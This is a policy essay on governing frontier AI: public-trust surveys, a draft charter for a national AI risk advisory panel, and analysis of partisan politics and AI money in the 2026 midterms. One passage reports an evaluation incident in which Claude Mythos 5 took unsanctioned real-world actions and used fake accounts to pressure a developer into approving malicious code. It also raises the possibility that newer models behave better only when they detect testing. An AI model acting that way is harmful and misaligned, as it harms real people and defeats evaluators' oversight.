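The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents most often wanted international scientific organizations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Next came national regulators, then independent scientific organizations, then the companies developing AI.

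Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 69% of respondents named researchers at universities or nonprofits, or international bodies, among the sources they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. One in five trusted nobody for such guidance. That share was higher among conservatives (29%) and Republican women (31%), so a panel of scientists would start with less trust on the political right.

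FLI campaigns for strict limits on AI, and parts of the survey probably favored its position. Before answering, people read that many researchers think AI could go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks. The survey also found that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% supported both. Some may have wanted a pause first and slow development later, but others were probably agreeing with each cautious option as it appeared. This tendency should affect the ranking of whom to trust less, because agreeing with everything doesn't favor one group over another.

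A survey by researchers at RAND, a policy research organization that does not campaign for a pause, offers a partial check. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) report asking 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate very capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Of those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. People who thought monitoring more important were more likely to support multinational partnerships.

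Sargent and colleagues count people who chose "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some of them may distrust everyone on the list, like the fifth of respondents in FLI's survey who trusted nobody. The question was also about who should run AI, not who should advise on it. Both surveys suggest that people prefer a body that no single company or government controls. The parties differ on how widely to cooperate with other countries. Gallup found that 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans wanted to develop AI with a large group of allies, though only 19% of Republicans wanted the country to work alone.

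### A model charter for a national panel

The pandemic supplies many of the rules a national panel would need. OECD's *Scientific advice in crises* (2022), the summary of a workshop held by an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, recommends open criteria for choosing advisors, rotating them, publishing promptly and protecting them from political attacks. A short charter that adds rules for company evidence could read:

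1. The panel assesses severe risks from frontier AI. It chooses its own subjects, and it also answers questions from ministers and legislators, which it publishes on the day they arrive.
2. It has 15 members with five-year terms, and three terms end each year. At least five members come from fields other than AI.
3. The national academies of science and engineering draw up a shortlist from open applications. The legislature approves each member by a two-thirds vote. If it fails to act within 90 days, the academies fill the seat for one year.
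4. The government may remove a member only for misconduct, incapacity or an undisclosed conflict of interest. It must give written reasons, and the member can appeal to a court.
5. Members hold no shares in AI companies and publish five years of income and grants. No more than five may have worked for an AI company, or relied on a single AI donor, in the past three years. They sit out assessments of that company or of anything that donor funds.
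6. Companies that train frontier models must give the panel's cleared staff the evidence they request. A company may ask to keep trade secrets or dangerous details out of print, and a judge settles disputes within 30 days. The panel always states what is missing and whether its conclusions depend on it.
7. The panel publishes its advice within 14 days, or before the government acts on it if that is sooner. It may hold back dangerous details.
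8. It reports the spread of members' estimates and publishes minority opinions. Members may sign them or leave them unsigned.
9. It describes the options and their likely effects. Elected officials choose, and explain in writing if they reject a factual finding.
10. Three members share the public speaking. No member endorses candidates while serving. The law fixes the panel's budget for five years, including money for members' security and legal defense.

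The two-thirds vote is the riskiest rule because a minority party could block every candidate. To reduce that risk, the academies can fill seats temporarily. Opponents could then say that scientists appoint each other, but the one-year term for these appointments limits the damage. Rule 9 may annoy experts who think one option is clearly right, but they can say so before they join or after they leave.

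### If a new government dismisses the members

Under this charter, the dismissals would be unlawful without a reason specific to each member, and each member could challenge their dismissal in court. A government that instead waited for seats to open could fill three in its first year and six by the end of its second, so it would not reach a majority of eight until the third year. Every appointee would also need a two-thirds vote, which would usually require some support from the other party.

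A charter can't stop a legislature that wants to abolish the panel, but it must at least be a law, since a president can revoke an executive order in a day. In the United States, the president's lawyers would also argue that the Constitution allows him to remove the members, and the Supreme Court has widened the president's removal power since 2020. A panel that only gives advice would have a better defense against that argument than a regulator that can issue fines or licenses. That is one reason to keep the panel separate from the regulator and to leave enforcement of rule 6 to the judge.

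The academies should also keep a copy of the panel's publications and unclassified records. If a government replaced the panel, the former members could continue their work using the same evidence, as medical societies did with vaccine advice, and readers could compare the old advice with the new.

### If a company withholds data

If a company refused to hand over its internal monitoring records, the panel would go to the judge and publish a notice describing what it had asked for. It could give an opinion before the judge ruled, because the refusal is itself evidence.

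Suppose the panel initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the company's model is seriously misaligned. It estimates that companies refuse disclosure requests 20% of the time when the model is fine and 60% of the time when it is not. After a refusal, the panel's estimate rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. If companies refused half of all requests whatever the model was like, the estimate would stay at 10% after a refusal. A second benefit of making disclosure routine is therefore that refusals become more informative.

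The case is harder when a company hands over everything and then asks to keep most of it unpublished, as Anthropic did in November. The judge would have to separate dangerous details and real trade secrets from material that is merely embarrassing. Judges know little about AI, so the panel's staff would need to explain why each item matters. The charter also provides no remedy if a foreign company ignores the request. The EU has a large market and can threaten such a company's sales there, but a small country could probably only publish the refusal.

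### If the members disagree about a release

Suppose the government asks an advisory committee about a new model, and nine members put the chance of a serious incident in its first year at 1% while six put it at 10%. If the committee had to reach consensus, it might report the average, 4.6%, which no member believes and which could mislead the minister.

Suppose an incident would cost $10 billion, and a 60-day delay for more tests would cost $300 million and halve the risk. The delay would save $50 million in expected harm if the nine are right and $500 million if the six are right. It is worth its cost only if the risk is above 6%. Both the average estimate and a majority vote would favor immediate release, but a minister who saw only those results wouldn't learn that the decision depends on which group is right. If an incident could cost $100 billion, the delay would be worth its cost at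 any risk above 0.6%, so both groups' estimates would support it.

The panel should therefore publish both estimates, the reasons for each, and the test that would best distinguish between them. A recent dispute shows why the reasons matter. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI reported on August 4, 2026, that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, a practice it has since stopped. In one run, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

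In October AISI and Anthropic each published further analysis. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been better trained, which would be a reason to release them, or they may have been able to tell they were being tested, in which case the results couldn't be trusted. A minister who saw only the agreed finding, that newer models behaved better, would not know to ask which explanation was right.

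## Should AI risk experts work with partisan allies?

Advocacy groups can reasonably work with partisan allies if they look for them in both parties. Researchers who advise governments should stay out of elections, because an advisor whom one party sees as an opponent loses access whenever that party wins. People who work on AI risk disagree about this, and the November 2026 midterms provided new evidence.

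### Four positions

One argument for avoiding partisan allies altogether is that if opposition to AI rules became part of a party's identity, that party could block federal legislation for years, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. People who take this view often cite gun control, which was mainly a question of crime prevention until hard-liners took over the National Rifle Association in 1977. Gun rights later became a mark of Republican loyalty, and Congress now rarely passes limits on guns, even though most voters in both parties support some. Protecting the ozone layer, by contrast, won support from both parties. Ronald Reagan's administration signed the 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals damaging it, and the Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0. The damage was easy to measure, and the main manufacturers came to accept the phase-out.

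A less demanding position is for experts to fight for AI rules but keep quiet about other causes. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth, goes on television to warn people, and posts about zoning reform between appearances. Viewers would wonder how real the asteroid was. The essay accepts that AI safety is political, since its supporters want licenses, liability and treaties. It advises safety organizations to take no position on unrelated subjects, the movement's most public people to keep their other causes private, and the movement as a whole to cultivate champions on the left and the right.

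One reader replied that avoiding the left had already done harm, because safety-minded people who lacked the left's suspicion of commercial motives joined AI companies and helped them race. That is a serious objection to joining those companies, but a researcher can distrust them without taking a public position on immigration.

The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argues for accepting partisan allies. He thinks adopting a popular cause makes a politician look better without making the cause look worse. His examples include President Trump's retreats on tariffs and on the surge of federal agents in Minneapolis, both after intense Democratic criticism. Trump could probably stop frontier AI development by himself, so Lovely wants as many people with large audiences as possible to press him, and most large audiences are partisan. He also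 wants donors to fund right-wing groups that work on AI risk.

The tariff example is weaker than it looks because investors as well as Democrats were pushing Trump to retreat. He paused most of his tariffs in April 2025 after a sell-off in government bonds. Investors would probably push him not to limit AI, and Lovely himself expects Trump to see limits as bad for the stock market.

The most pessimistic position is that the parties will split over AI whatever experts do, because American parties divide over nearly everything voters care about. Its supporters want Congress to pass what it can while few people are watching, which the writers Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias have called "Secret Congress". The political scientist Frances Lee, who co-wrote *In Covid's Wake*, found some support for the idea in Senate votes from 1981 to 2004. The parties divided more on subjects on the president's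 agenda, even when those subjects had little to do with ideology.

### How climate change became partisan

Supporters of all four positions can cite the history of climate change. Voters split along party lines in the decade after 1997, and by about 2010 nearly all politicians had too.

Early on, the parties differed little on climate change. George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect when he ran for president in 1988, and his administration signed the UN climate convention in 1992. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that required emissions cuts from rich countries but not from developing ones. The Clinton administration agreed to such a treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, a few months later. Gallup found that year that about half of each party's supporters thought global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats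 and about two-fifths of Republicans thought so. Most of the early gap therefore came from Democrats becoming more convinced. Republican belief fell more steeply over the next two years, while a Democratic president was pressing Congress to limit emissions.

In climate politics, industry money came first. From 1989 the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group of oil, coal and car companies, opposed limits on emissions and stressed doubts about the science. *Institutionalizing delay* (Brulle 2014) examined 91 think tanks, trade associations and advocacy groups that opposed climate action and found a combined income of about $900 million a year. That income funded all their work, so the amount they spent on climate is unknown. From 2008 Americans for Prosperity, a group founded by the oil billionaires Charles and David Koch, also asked candidates to sign a pledge against climate taxes, and hundreds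 of Republicans did.

Democratic politicians seem to have shaped what ordinary Republicans heard about climate change more than organized skeptics did. For *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula examined more than 8,000 news stories and found that organized skeptics received little coverage. Democratic politicians appeared more often and consistently supported action, while Republicans' messages were few and, for a long time, ambiguous. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Merkley and Stecula found evidence that Republican skepticism grew partly as a backlash against Democratic messages. The best-known climate campaigner was Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president.

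These accounts are compatible. Industry money probably did more to keep Republican officeholders from supporting emissions limits, and prominent Democrats gave Republican voters a reason to see climate change as the other party's issue. We can't know what would have happened without Gore or without the oil companies, so how much each contributed remains uncertain.

The partisan split over climate change held back legislation. The House passed a bill to limit emissions in 2009 with eight Republican votes, but it failed in the Senate. Congress passed no climate law as large until 2022, when Democrats passed one without any Republican votes, and a Republican Congress undid much of it in 2025. Yet in December 2020 Trump signed a spending package that included a steep phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Few voters noticed, as supporters of quiet lawmaking would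 expect.

Climate change is a problem for Lovely's argument, since many climate policies polled well and still lost Republican support after Democrats adopted them. He could answer that voters never ranked climate among their top concerns, so Republicans lost little by opposing it. In experiments by Flores and colleagues, people liked a plan less when the other side proposed it, which also counts against his argument.

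*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* claims that climate activists hurt themselves by commenting on every other cause. That claim has less support, since research on news coverage points to politicians as the source of the harm. The essay's advice is still sound for individual experts, because Alabrese and colleagues found that political posts make scientists less credible.

Partisan allies can also lose interest. Many of the Democrats who won in 2026 had not made climate a central campaign issue, according to *Did the Midterms Kill Climate Politics?* (Aronoff, 2026).

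### What the money did in the 2026 midterms

Counts of AI money in the midterms differ slightly. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million up to November 6 and divides it among three camps. The "populists" in the table want to make the AI industry's money a liability for any candidate who takes it.

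| Camp | Main donors | Spending on candidates | November results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, led by Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million each | $27.9 million | Lost all three competitive races it chose; won mostly safe seats |
| Safety, led by Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit | $44.4 million, together with the populists | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
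| Populists: Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Included above | All the candidates they opposed lost |

The industry probably spent more than the table shows. By April, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The network had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign, and spending on candidates explains less than a quarter of the difference. Some of the $140 million may have been pledges, and some of the rest is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept, says the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies.

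The two sides fought hardest in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Safety groups spent $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and told both sides he wouldn't take cues from them.

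In November, the candidate Leading the Future spent the most on in a competitive race was Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. It spent $4.8 million according to press reports, or $3.2 million according to the federal filings that Gage uses. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network's wins elsewhere are weak evidence of its power, because political groups can raise their win rates by giving to candidates who were going to win anyway. For example, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the cryptocurrency industry's main group won 74 of 74 races where its candidate was the favorite and 10 of 18 competitive ones.

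The populists' perfect record should be read with the same caution. The eleven wins count Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten people they opposed were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. If each of those nine had a 90% chance of losing without any AI money, all nine would lose about 39% of the time even if the races were independent. The chance would be higher in a national wave, which moves results together.

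Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes a similar mistake when it stresses that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favoring AI. That figure means little unless we know what share of the Republicans who won also had such records.

Voters did care about AI. In a poll cited in *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more people named corruption or the cost of living. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide most votes. That seems right for Congress, but voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. They were voting on a data center rather than a party, so limits on the industry can win without a partisan ally, at least where people care enough to hold a vote.

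Democrats have nevertheless begun to claim the issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about holding technology companies accountable in 136 federal and governors' races, compared with two Democratic ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns for this message, so its claim that the ads win votes needs independent support. The ads were mostly about electricity bills, data centers and billionaire donors, not loss of control. Winners used the same themes in the speeches collected in *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026). Sherrod Brown said "I do not work for data centers" after beating Husted.

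An AI risk expert who joins this coalition will have to decide whether opposing data centers is part of reducing AI risk or a separate cause. A moratorium could count as part of reducing AI risk, because fewer data centers would slow the training of new models. But most of its supporters want lower bills or quieter neighborhoods, and may lose interest once companies pay for their own power. Data centers are also the AI issue that most divides Republican and Democratic lawmakers. On Newsweek's scale from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), Republicans in Congress average 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, while the parties are close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security.

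### Have Republican supporters of limits lost influence?

Republicans who want limits on AI have lost seats and will soon lose their committee chairs, but Democrats now need the ones who remain.

Before the election, Republicans who disagreed with Trump about AI risk were gaining confidence. In September, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers rejected his claim that AI danger is a hoax, according to MS NOW interviews reported in Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's view "the least popular position in America." Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for Senate in Michigan, said a warning from Dario Amodei had persuaded him that AI development must slow down.

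Rogers lost in November, as did most of the Republicans Public First supported, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Public First had spent money on both parties to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue, but its allies in Congress ended up mostly Democratic. But a candidate's party did not always show which side supported them. In one Florida House race, AI safety donors backed the Republican and industry donors backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won.

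Senator Josh Hawley has responded by urging Republicans to pass a national moratorium on data centers before they lose the Senate. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) names two Republican senators as possible allies, Roger Marshall of Kansas and Husted, who had both lost their seats ten days earlier.

The surviving Republicans will have some leverage in the new Congress. Hashim wrote the morning after the vote that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to reach the two-thirds of each chamber required to override a veto. Even after a landslide, Democrats would therefore need Republican votes to pass a bill that Trump refuses to sign, which is the best practical argument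 against relying on one party.

Some Republicans want their party to change course on AI for its own benefit. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Sean Spicer (2026), Trump's first press secretary, argues that writing what he calls Trump's AI accord into law would let the party win the issue by 2028. His argument fits Lovely's prediction that a popular cause will attract politicians from the side that lost on it.

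### Campaigners and advisors

Most of the argument about partisan allies concerns advocacy groups such as Public First, and its conclusions don't apply to researchers who sit on scientific panels or evaluate models. An advocacy group exists to win political fights, and its members and donors expect it to take sides, but a researcher who advises a government needs the next government to listen too.

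The public may not distinguish AI risk experts from their partisan allies. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI, but the experiments on Nature's endorsement of Joe Biden and on the arrested climate scientist suggest that some of the blame spreads to colleagues. Lasher, who had just run in a race with a lot of AI money, described its two sides as "two big AI companies". The tracker Gage uses labels both safety groups and populists "pro-safety", though they disagree about whether the danger is the technology or the people who control it.

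Money also links the two roles. Anthropic paid for much of Public First's campaign and gives METR's evaluators access to its models. A Republican who lost to a candidate backed by Public First has little reason to see those evaluators as neutral, even if METR took no part in the campaign. Amodei and some Anthropic researchers also gave to Public First's political committees under their own names. Federal law makes donations above $200 public, so an opponent can look up an expert's donations before a hearing.

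Researchers who want to advise both parties should not donate to candidates or political committees, or work for organizations that do. They can still testify for a bill. Campaign groups can help by hiring their own experts instead of featuring independent ones in their advertisements.

### What each position predicts

Only some of the people in this debate make forecasts. The other predictions below follow from their arguments.

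| Position | In 2027 | By the November 2028 election | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid partisan allies | Republican worry about AI falls as Democrats campaign on it, and few Republicans vote for Democrats' bills | No major federal law on frontier AI | Eleven or more Republican senators back a strong bill led by Democrats |
| Avoid other causes | Groups that speak only about AI keep Republican co-sponsors, and groups with wider agendas lose them | The single-issue groups still have champions in both parties | Republicans treat both kinds of group alike |
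| Accept partisan allies | Trump moves toward binding limits under Democratic pressure | Republican candidates promise AI limits of their own | Trump hardens his position and Republican voters follow him |
| Expect a split and pass laws quietly | Prominent bills fail along party lines, while narrow rules pass inside spending or defense bills | The partisan gap on AI is about as wide as the one on climate | A prominent bill passes with large majorities of both parties |

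An early vote is some evidence against the last position. In July 2025, after weeks of publicity, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But removing a ban is easier than agreeing on a rule, and Democrats had not yet made AI a campaign theme.

Two journalists have made conflicting forecasts. Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, to pass in the first few months of 2027. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, wrote before the election that a federal consensus was unlikely until early 2029, whichever party won Congress. If Congress passes such a bill by the summer and Trump vetoes it, Hashim will have been right that Congress would act, and Basu that a federal law was unlikely. An override vote would then show how many Republicans will support AI limits against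 their own president.
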